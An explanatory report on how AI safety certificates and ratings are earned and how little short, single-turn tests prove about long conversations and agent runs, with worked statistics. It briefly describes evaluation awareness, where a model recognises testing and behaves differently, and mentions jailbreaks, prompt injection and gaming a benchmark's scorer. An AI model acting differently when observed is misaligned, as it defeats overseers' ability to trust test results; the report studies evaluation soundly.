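# Do short safety certifications show how AI systems behave in extended real-world use?

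## What a safety certificate claims

A safety certificate for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a grade, label, mark or audit opinion issued after a test to tell outsiders that the system is acceptably safe. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) distinguishes self-certification, in which a company assesses its own system, from third-party certification by an independent body. Either way, most of the buyers, insurers, regulators and parents who rely on the result took no part in the test. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes certification as what lets governments, businesses and the public trust that a system has met agreed safety thresholds.

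Demand for such assurance is growing. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three AI assessment schemes. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, BSI cited research finding that 67 percent of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. BSI sells that kind of validation, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, signed in June, that sets up a pilot programme for independent organisations to check AI systems against objectives the state defines.

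### Models, chatbots and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a language model. A turn is one user message and the system's reply. The company offering the chatbot usually adds standing instructions and filters, and sometimes a search over its own documents. All of these affect the replies, so the same model can be used in both a careful chatbot and a careless one. BSI's scheme for language-model applications therefore tests the finished application as well as the model underneath, according to Biometric Update.

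An agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human input. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe it as a language model inside a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and feedback loops that developers wrap around the model. At each step the model revises a plan or calls a tool, such as a web search or a file editor. The result of that call, or the error message, feeds into the next step, and the loop runs until the agent finishes or hits a limit. A run can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. The important difference for safety is that agents act directly on their environment and on the systems they connect to, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. An agent can delete files itself,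 for example, while a chatbot's bad advice to delete them has no effect until a person follows it.

### From prompts to a grade

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a deliberate attempt to make a system produce harmful output or take a harmful action. In the usual sequence, described by Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, testers assemble a set of adversarial prompts, send them to the system, score the replies for harmfulness, compare the scores with those of earlier versions or with a fixed threshold, and publish the results. For a certificate, the issuer also turns the scores into a letter, a mark or a phrase.

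A safety rating can condense thousands of test results into a few words. According to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), an institute at the American non-profit Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts on OpenAI's chatbot for teenagers and published a rating of "unacceptable risk".

One finding behind the rating shows how much results can depend on the test set-up. The testers used more than a dozen newly created teen accounts, linked to parent accounts, and sent explicit prompts about suicidal intent, self-harm and eating disorders. In sessions of up to an hour, none of those accounts triggered the promised notification to a parent. OpenAI answered that teen and parent accounts must be linked for three hours before notifications can arrive. Common Sense Media replied that this applied to some of its accounts but not all, and stood by its findings.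 Four notifications did come through in the broader testing, all from accounts with longer conversation histories. This failing grade was based on what testers saw happen. Knowing where and for how long they looked is even more important for a passing grade, because it rests on their not having seen problems.

### What the testers count

A clean result means that nobody observed harmful behaviour during the test. For agents, this depends heavily on what the testers record. Kirgis and colleagues note that most agent benchmarks log only whether the final outcome was right. Such a benchmark would miss a harmful step that an agent took on the way to the right outcome. It would also give the same score to two agents that failed the same programming task, even if one made a small syntax error and the other deleted a whole branch of the project's code.

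The harm rate is the share of trials that end in harm, so it means little unless a trial is defined, for example as a prompt, a conversation, an agent run or an hour of use. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 document on its Claude models. Anthropic reported that for four of 328 test prompts (1.2 percent), the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Users receive individual responses, but the harm rate per response is unknown because the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the document does not include the number that were harmful.

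By Kaur's account, an expert attacker who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial. Kaur also objects to treating the harm rate as a property of the model alone, because it also depends on the method of attack, the scoring rule, the kind of threat considered and how testers drew the sample. A stricter scorer who flags borderline replies will report a higher rate for the same model.

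Exposure is the total amount of use the testers observed, summed over all conversations or runs. Observation length is how long they followed any single conversation or run. A thousand conversations of one turn and five conversations of 200 turns both give an exposure of 1,000 turns, but only the long conversations show how the system behaves at turn 150.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot earns a certificate after receiving 520 adversarial prompts, each in a fresh conversation, and giving no harmful reply. AdvBench, a widely used public set of adversarial prompts, is the same size. The chatbot then serves a million conversations a day, some of them 200 turns long. The exposure in the test was 520 turns, fewer than in three of these long conversations combined. The observation length was one turn, so nobody has seen the chatbot answer a second message.

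### The inference from test to use

Someone who reads the certificate and then relies on the chatbot is making an argument, usually without spelling it out:

1. The system passed test T.
2. T is informative about use U.
3. So the system is acceptably safe in U.

Anyone with the test logs can check the first line. The second is a bridge assumption, a premise that links behaviour in the test to behaviour in use and that the test itself does not supply. The 520 clean replies do not show how closely those prompts resemble the conversations that real users will have. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general pattern as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. They borrow an image from the psychologist Michael Kane, in which the steps of such an argument are the spans of a bridge. If one span fails, the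 conclusion can fail even if the others hold.

A short argument of Kaur's shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose that a system does harm in only one kind of conversation, which is vanishingly rare among the test prompts but makes up nearly all of real use. The test will almost certainly come out clean, and nearly every real conversation will end in harm. Nobody thinks that actual chatbots are like this, but the deliberately extreme case establishes a point of logic. A clean result limits the harm rate for prompts drawn the way the test drew them, but it places no limit on the harm rate in real use without some assumption connecting the two.

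Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes a similar argument using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that any set of observations fits more than one generalisation. The 520 clean replies fit the statement "this chatbot refuses harmful requests", but they fit equally well the statement "this chatbot refuses harmful requests that arrive as the first message and are worded like the testers' prompts". Both statements are consistent with every result in the test, but only the first implies that the chatbot would refuse a harmful request at turn 150. Testing more prompts of the same kind would not show which statement is true.

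Reynolds adds that getting from a test to a practical decision normally takes several steps, and that good evidence for each step may not support the decision, because the studies may have examined different systems, users or outcomes. He also cites a case in which the assumption itself proved wrong. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination (invented or false material) because the tools looked up source documents before answering. A later evaluation found hallucination on more than 17 percent of queries.

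The second premise may still be true. Kaur argues against the conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. If a harm is common enough that testers should expect to see it, its absence from a decent number of trials is real evidence. But the premise needs its own support, and how much is available depends on the harm, the test and the use.

### Where the second premise can fail

A test result has internal validity if it correctly measures what happened under the test's own conditions, and external validity if it holds for other users, settings and lengths of use. The chatbot's test lacks internal validity if the scorer overlooked a harmful reply among the 520. Even if all 520 scores are right, the test lacks external validity if the chatbot behaves differently in users' long conversations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns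 trials with human participants, lists short artificial tasks and rapidly changing AI systems among the threats to external validity. Both threats have counterparts in adversarial testing.

Which of the two kinds of validity a problem affects depends on what the evaluator claims. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a tight computing budget that stops an agent early. If the evaluator claims to have measured what the agent can do in general, the budget makes the measurement invalid. The measurement is valid if the claim covers only the agent under that budget, but the result may not carry over to other budgets.

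For the step from test to use, there are five ways to go wrong:

- The test may contain too few trials to catch a harm that is rare in any one conversation but frequent across a million of them.
- The trials may be unrepresentative, because the testers' prompts differ from what users and real attackers type.
- Each trial may be too short, and end before the turn or step at which failures begin.
- The system may recognise that someone is testing it, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.
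- The system or its setting may change after the test, for instance when the developer updates the model or a customer connects it to new tools.

Running more single-turn prompts increases the sample size, but even ten million of them would not show how a system behaves in a second turn. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test setting but that people interpret as evidence of broader safety. It gives the example of single-turn safety scores, which may reveal little about longer conversations or tool use. The name is unfortunate because the definition doesn't require any deception.

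### Three claims behind one mark

An issuer who awards the chatbot its certificate might mean any of three things by it.

The most modest claim a certificate can make is that the testers found no failure. It describes a past test of one version of the chatbot on 520 prompts. If the testers scored the replies correctly, the claim is true regardless of what the chatbot does in its first week of service.

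A stronger claim is "the harm rate is below x under these conditions". To make it, the issuer has to specify x, the unit of trial, the conditions and a level of confidence. For the chatbot, by Kaur's calculation, the claim would be that the harm rate is below 0.57 percent, at 95 percent confidence, for single prompts drawn in the same way as the 520. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certificates of this sort and stresses that outsiders can confirm or refute them by repeating the published sampling procedure on the deployed system. Statistics can test whether the rate is below x but can't determine what x should be. The paper insists that a certificate is only as meaningful as its threshold, which has to come from a process defensible to the people the system affects.

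A certificate may also claim that "the system is safe to use". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a specified purpose as a placeholder, to which the developer must attach more specific claims. Its example is a system for summarising documents within approved business environments. Even a claim that narrow needs an argument that the test results apply to real use, and a decision about how much harm is tolerable. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) notes that red-team reports can reveal unsafe behaviour, but someone must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether mitigations exist. If one in 100,000 of the chatbot's million daily conversations ended in harm, there would be ten harmful conversations a day. Whether ten is too many depends on whether the harm is an insult or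 encouragement to suicide.

A badge on a product page has no room for the purpose, the unit of trial or the value of x. A buyer can easily take it to mean "safe to use" when the issuer established only that no failure was found.

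## How current certificates are earned and how long they last

The chatbot tested on 520 prompts was hypothetical, and most real schemes test more than that. But they differ widely in how long testers observe a single conversation or run, and in what causes a result to stop being valid.

### AILuminate: one prompt, one reply

The AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association, assigns general-purpose chatbots one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The paper *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 1.0 works.

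The benchmark covers twelve hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, count as hazards only in some settings, such as a product for children.

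The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category, which MLCommons keeps confidential so that developers cannot tune their systems to them. Developers can practise on a second set of 12,000 drawn at random from the same pool. Three contracted suppliers wrote the prompts to imitate two kinds of user, one who asks outright for something harmful and one who tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither represents an expert who adapts each message to the last reply. That omission could matter a good deal, because in a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8 percent to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

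For each trial, the software sends one prompt and records one reply. A panel of language models scores the replies, because having people score them all would be slow and hard to repeat. MLCommons trained some of these models on replies that three human raters had labelled by majority vote. It tuned the panel to miss as few harmful replies as possible, even though this meant flagging many harmless ones. MLCommons keeps the panel's make-up secret because a developer who knew it could install the same panel as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system.

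The panel applies written rules, some of which are narrower than a reader might guess from the grade. Medical, legal, financial and electoral advice is acceptable if it carries a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is true. A chatbot that recommended the wrong dose of a drug and added "please consult a doctor" would ordinarily pass in that category.

### How the replies become a grade

The score S is the percentage of replies that break the rules:

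S = (unsafe replies ÷ all replies) × 100

MLCommons then divides S by the score of a reference system to get a ratio, S*. To find the reference, it takes the two best-scoring systems among those with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), and uses the worse score of the two. The grades follow from these figures:

- Excellent requires S of no more than 0.1 percent, whatever the reference scores.
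- Very Good requires S* of 0.5 or less, meaning at most half as many violations as the reference.
- Good covers an S* between 0.5 and 1.5.
- Fair runs from 1.5 up to 3.
- Poor is 3 or more.

Suppose the reference system gives 120 unsafe replies in the 12,000, a rate of 1 percent. A chatbot with 60 would then be Very Good, and one with 179 would still be Good. Excellent would allow 12. All of these grades allow some unsafe replies, and a buyer who sees only the word "Good" cannot work out the rate of unsafe replies. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would make every grade except Excellent harder to earn, so a chatbot's grade could change even if the chatbot did not.

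As of September 2025, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed grades for 15 systems: none Excellent, four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two Mistral models were graded Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output. Ghosh and colleagues report that mistakes by the scoring panel were the largest source of error they observed, and the resulting margin can span more than one grade.

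MLCommons says in its overview of the AILuminate benchmark that this version, which uses one-turn tests, excludes hazards that need "a longer context or repeated interactions", such as bias. Ghosh and colleagues add to these exclusions the dangers that emerge through extended dialogue and the cumulative effect of repeated use. Citing an AILuminate grade as evidence about long conversations therefore goes beyond what MLCommons claims.

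An AILuminate grade has no fixed expiry date, but it depends on the test and the product staying the same. Once MLCommons retires a version of the benchmark, companies must label results from it as obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. A company that advertises a grade must also keep the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the weights and the safety features as they were in the test. If it adds a new system prompt, it must present the product as untested. MLCommons may check compliance by technical means and periodic declarations, and it can ban a system permanently for a breach. The written terms are strict, but they rely heavily on developers reporting their own changes.

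### The missing multi-turn version

MLCommons has worked on longer tests for some time. In mid-2025 it brought 34 organisations together to discuss how to evaluate agents, and asked what evidence they would want when deciding whether to launch an agent that could place orders or issue refunds (MLCommons, 2025). In February 2026 it released version 0.1 of its principles for agent benchmarks and asked for feedback (MLCommons, 2026). The principles are arranged in ascending levels of maturity, starting at "research grade".

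As of May 2026, the grades did not yet cover agents. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* listed the chatbot safety benchmark and a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a system's safeguards. It listed agents only as a workstream developing a future standard. A multi-turn agent benchmark came out in July, and its name could be mistaken for that of a safety test. Xu (2026) explains in *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* that it measures how efficiently computing systems handle long agent workloads, so a good result is evidence of speed and has no bearing on safety.

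### AIUC-1: an annual certificate for agents

Companies that sell AI agents can already buy a certificate called AIUC-1 from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for business agents (Fortune, 2025). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser counts more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. A control is a safeguard the vendor must have in place, such as a limit on which tools the agent can use.

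According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, AIUC starts the certification process by comparing the vendor's policies, documents and technical safeguards with the standard. It then works with the vendor to fill any gaps. It runs adversarial tests only after that, for risks including invented answers and prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of the agent. The process ends with an audit.

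The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks, though Fin, which sells customer-service agents, gives a range of four to ten weeks in *AIUC-1 Certification*. That time includes paperwork and repairs, so the agent is under observation for only part of it.

Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says the testing includes "thousands of adversarial scenarios" based on real incidents. That figure doesn't show how long each scenario is, and one could be a single poisoned email or a chain of 200 tool calls.

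AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, gives a hypothetical example of a test for an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. The vendor supplies evidence that the agent can reach only approved tools, that its transactions have limits and that a log records each call. Testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and decide matters outside its remit. Such testing is closer to an agent's real work than a question-and-answer test.

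According to Fin, the certificate lasts 12 months, provided that technical testing takes place at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements for outside parties to test for harmful, out-of-scope and other high-risk outputs at that interval, and Schellman also describes quarterly testing. An agent that changes the day after a retest could therefore run for almost three months before the next one. In its own submission, AIUC recommends targeted reassessment after a material change, such as a new model version, a different system prompt, additional tools or wider permissions.

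Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. This is good advice because the retests are the most useful part of the scheme for anyone relying on an agent ten months after certification.

### Who decides what AIUC tests

Zeltser's more basic complaint is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data flows to include. A company might certify a cautious help-desk agent and display the badge beside a more powerful product. He recommends checking which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

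In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposes defining an agent as software that pursues an externally specified goal and can, with some autonomy, choose and carry out actions. It also argues that testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment is under adequate control. This is only a partial answer, because it is advice to financial regulators and does not stop a vendor from submitting a narrow product for certification.

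The other criticism concerns financial conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. The vendor chooses the auditor, who collects evidence and writes the report, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who finds conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser himself compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated and issued ratings that turned out to be inflated.

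AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to test agents properly, because it loses money if the agents it certifies cause losses. How strong that reason is depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. A firm that only arranged policies for another insurer would have less reason to avoid bad certificates than one that paid the claims itself.

The division of labour provides a partial check. Schellman presents itself as an independent assessor only, and BSI also offers the certificate, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Under the arrangement Schellman describes, however, AIUC still runs the adversarial tests, which supply the evidence about how an agent behaves.

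### A consumer rating with longer tests

The Youth AI Safety Institute used a very different procedure to rate OpenAI's chatbot for teenagers an "unacceptable risk". *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports testing from 13 July to 17 August and from 25 August to 28 September, with OpenAI announcing its teen mode between the two periods. The institute ran roughly half of its 4,000-odd prompts in each period, repeating many of them to compare the product before and after the announcement.

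Much of this work still consisted of set prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, and testers recorded whether each reply provided one. The share of replies naming a crisis hotline fell from 33 percent before the launch to 23 percent after it. The share offering any resource, including a named professional or general medical help, fell from 77 to 74 percent. The institute requires 95 percent on five especially severe harms, and the chatbot fell below that on three: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

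The institute also wrote four teenage characters, each with a backstory and instructions for how their disclosures should deepen. Testers played them in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. They used other accounts for weeks, which produced findings that no one-turn test could have. On one account that a parent had linked before the launch, testers ran 990 prompts over several weeks and received two parental notifications. One came three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other came three days after it, so an evaluator who closed the account that evening would have recorded at most one.

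Break reminders show even more clearly why observation length matters. OpenAI had promised that the chatbot might suggest breaks. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw two reminders, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts split among several chats. Those sessions involved more total use, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, though two reminders are too few to establish this.

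The overall rating is a judgement about how severe and likely each harm is, and one severe failure can decide it. The institute found that the chatbot generally refused to supply self-harm methods or take part in sexual roleplay, but still rated it unacceptable because of the missed crisis referrals. A company could reasonably dispute that weighting while accepting all the counts behind the rating.

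The assessment also has weaknesses that the institute acknowledges. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen mode may not have caused the drop in hotline referrals. The institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed with one another. It tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area and left out voice mode and group chats. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say in the rating.

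The rating has no stated expiry date. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "high risk" in October 2025 and its mental-health support "unacceptable" that November, and the new assessment replaces both ratings. In practice, a rating stood for about a year while the product changed substantially.

### China's question bank

China makes testing a condition of offering many generative AI services to the public. TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, describes the test. The provider compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from threats to state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people check the answers, at least 90 percent of which must be acceptable. Keyword filters and automated classifiers each check a sample of at least 1,000 as well,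 with the same 90 percent threshold.

A second test measures refusals. The provider draws at least 300 questions that the system should refuse, and the system must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The provider also draws at least 300 questions that the system should answer, and the system may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. This second set guards against systems that pass safety tests by refusing nearly everything.

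A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, a far looser threshold than AILuminate's limit for Excellent. The unit assessed is again a single question and its answer, and the document sets no minimum conversation length. Providers may run the assessment themselves or hire someone, so a company can write the questions, test its own system and mark the answers before submitting the results to the regulator. The document calls for a new assessment after important model updates. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

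### What American law and the White House accord ask for

American lawmakers have concentrated on who should do the checking. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes one family of proposals, in which the state chooses the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations that compete to certify developers against them. Connecticut's pilot programme is a version of this idea. So was California's SB 813 as introduced in 2025, which would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, dealt with the auditors, including their enrolment with a state agency. Neither bill, in its 2025 version, specified how many trials to run or how long testing should last.

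The AI Frontiers article objects that developers who pick their own certifier will have a conflict of interest. It proposes requiring them to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers stake their own capital on each risk assessment. AIUC's founders claim that their scheme creates a similar incentive.

At the federal level, outside evaluation is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In NPR's account, the pledge sets no minimum period or amount of testing. NPR also reported that no law yet mandates outside evaluation, though that may soon change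 because Illinois's SB 315 reportedly requires audits from 2028.

With no required minimum, the developer largely decides how long an outside evaluator gets. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days to examine its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often requires 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the work is rushed because the companies have "all the bargaining power".

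With enough computers, SecureBio could run thousands of conversations in four days of access. But four days is too short to observe anything that takes a week to appear, and it leaves little time to read the logs or follow up on a strange result.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less accurate as testing moves from a model to a full system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation. Some evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

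None of them concluded that testing is useless. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, counted evaluation results among the best evidence about the safety of these models. Mallen thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. These are informed opinions from people who make their living by evaluation, so they have an interest in its reputation. That also makes their doubts about applying results beyond the test setting harder to dismiss.

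The table sets out the terms of the four schemes.

| Scheme | Number of trials | Length of each trial | Who tests | What is issued | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate 1.0 | 12,000 prompts | One prompt and one reply | MLCommons, with automated scoring | A grade from Poor to Excellent | No fixed date; obsolete when MLCommons retires the version, void for a changed system |
| AIUC-1 | "Thousands" of scenarios, according to Schellman | Schellman's summary gives none | AIUC; an accredited firm audits the evidence | A certificate | After 12 months, with tests at least every three months, according to Fin |
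| ChatGPT for Teens assessment | More than 4,000 prompts | From single prompts to chats of an hour or more; some accounts ran for weeks | Youth AI Safety Institute | A risk rating on a five-level scale | No stated date |
| China's TC260-003 (2024) | At least 1,000 questions for each method of checking, plus 600 on refusals | One question and one answer; no minimum conversation | The provider or a firm it hires | An assessment for the regulator | No fixed date; repeat after important model updates |

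## How much a clean test result proves

The number of trials limits what a clean result can prove, however well testers choose their prompts. To isolate that limit, suppose that the hypothetical chatbot's 520 prompts are a fair sample of what users will send, and that its reply to one prompt does not affect its reply to the next. Kaur's comparison of test prompts with real queries gives reason to doubt the first assumption.

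### The rule of three

Let p be the harm rate per prompt. One prompt gets a harmless reply with probability 1 − p, so n independent prompts all get harmless replies with probability

(1 − p)^n

A chatbot that answers 1 percent of prompts harmfully has a 0.5 percent chance of answering 520 prompts without a harmful response. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 59 percent, so a clean result would not rule out that rate.

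To get an upper bound, statisticians look for the harm rate at which a clean result would still turn up one time in twenty. That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful reply, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on the harm rate at about 0.58 percent. The exact calculation gives 0.57 percent, or about 5,700 harmful replies per million prompts. The clean result doesn't suggest that the rate is that high, but 520 prompts are too few to rule it out.

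Medicine has relied on the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The upper bound on the new agent's rate of serious reactions is 1.8 percent, twelve times the known rate for the old one. Showing with the same confidence that the new agent is no worse would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

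The rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, according to the drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For a chatbot, the natural subgroups are kinds of harm. AILuminate uses 1,000 prompts per hazard category, so a category with no failures would have an upper bound of 0.3 percent on its failure rate. If the 520 prompts were split equally among twelve categories, each would get about 43, and the bound for a category with no failures would be about 7 percent.

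### What 95 percent confidence means

The 95 percent describes how the method performs over many tests. If the chatbot's harm rate were above 0.57 percent, fewer than one in twenty such tests would come out clean. The probability that this chatbot's rate is below 0.57 percent also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

Winkler and colleagues show how much earlier knowledge can matter. They assume that the new contrast agent probably resembles the old one, with a 95 percent chance that its risk is below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, that upper limit falls to 0.11 percent, far below the 1.8 percent from the rule of three. The result still depends on the starting assumption if we claim to know nothing beforehand, because statisticians have several standard ways to represent ignorance, and these give very different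 answers with small samples.

A developer could make the same kind of argument from the record of an earlier model. The strength of that argument depends on how similar the two models are, and the developer has an interest in exaggerating the similarity. The rule of three at least doesn't require a judgement about similarity.

The rule's cautious upper bound can mislead, though, when someone uses it in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The screening programme had returned about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 percent if they used the rule's upper bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3 percent if they used their best estimate of that rate. Similarly, if a safety monitor had never raised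 a false alarm, anyone who assumed the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that record would be too quick to dismiss its first alarm.

### How often an unsafe system passes

An issuer can also choose a harm rate p that it considers unacceptable and calculate the chance that a system with that rate would pass anyway, which is the chance of false certification. Keeping that chance below 5 percent takes at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) prompts. The table gives Kaur's figures.

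| Harm rate per prompt | Prompts needed to hold false certification below 5% | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts | With 2,100 prompts | With 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Testing for a harm rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many prompts. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, seven have the 299 prompts needed to test for a rate of 1 percent. The largest has 2,100, too few for a rate of 0.1 percent.

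These figures assume one attempt. Suppose a company may retake the test with fresh prompts and publish only the pass. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one clean 520-prompt test rises from 59 percent with one attempt to 93 percent with three, without any change to the chatbot. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts the company made.

Comparing two products takes far more data than setting an upper limit on the harm rate of one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per chatbot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 23 percent, so a buyer can't safely rank two chatbots by small differences in their scores on a test of that size.

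### How far a clean result should change a buyer's mind

Kaur's main tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result is under two hypotheses. Suppose a buyer thinks that the chatbot's harm rate is either p₁, which is too high, or p₀, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]^n

The buyer's odds before the test that the chatbot is too harmful, multiplied by this ratio, give the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero makes the higher rate very unlikely.

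Kaur sets p₀ at half of p₁ because safety reports most commonly claim a 50 percent reduction in harm. If the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 520 clean replies give a ratio of 0.07. A buyer who started at even odds should then think there is a 7 percent chance that the chatbot has the higher rate. If the rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77, and that chance falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

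A buyer can also choose the ratio first, which Kaur calls τ, and work out the number of prompts:

n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Reducing the odds that a system is unsafe tenfold (τ = 0.1) takes 458 prompts when the higher rate is 1 percent, 4,602 at 0.1 percent and 46,049 at 0.01 percent. Kaur derives the right value of τ as 1 ÷ (L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds that the system is unsafe before the test. A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts at even odds needs τ = 0.01, which raises the three sample sizes to 915, 9,204 and 92,097.

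Below a certain harm rate, the test needed to meet the standard is too large for anyone to run. If N is the largest feasible number of independent trials, and p₀ is again half of p₁, that rate is about 2 × ln(1/τ) ÷ N. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the ceiling and asks only that a clean result halve the odds, which puts the boundary at about 0.0014 percent, or one harmful reply in 72,000. She argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that help with biological or nuclear weapons falls below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of how often models provide it.

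She assumes a ceiling of 100,000 prompts, but software could send a million. That would lower the boundary tenfold if the prompts were independent, though writing a million truly different prompts is much harder than sending them.

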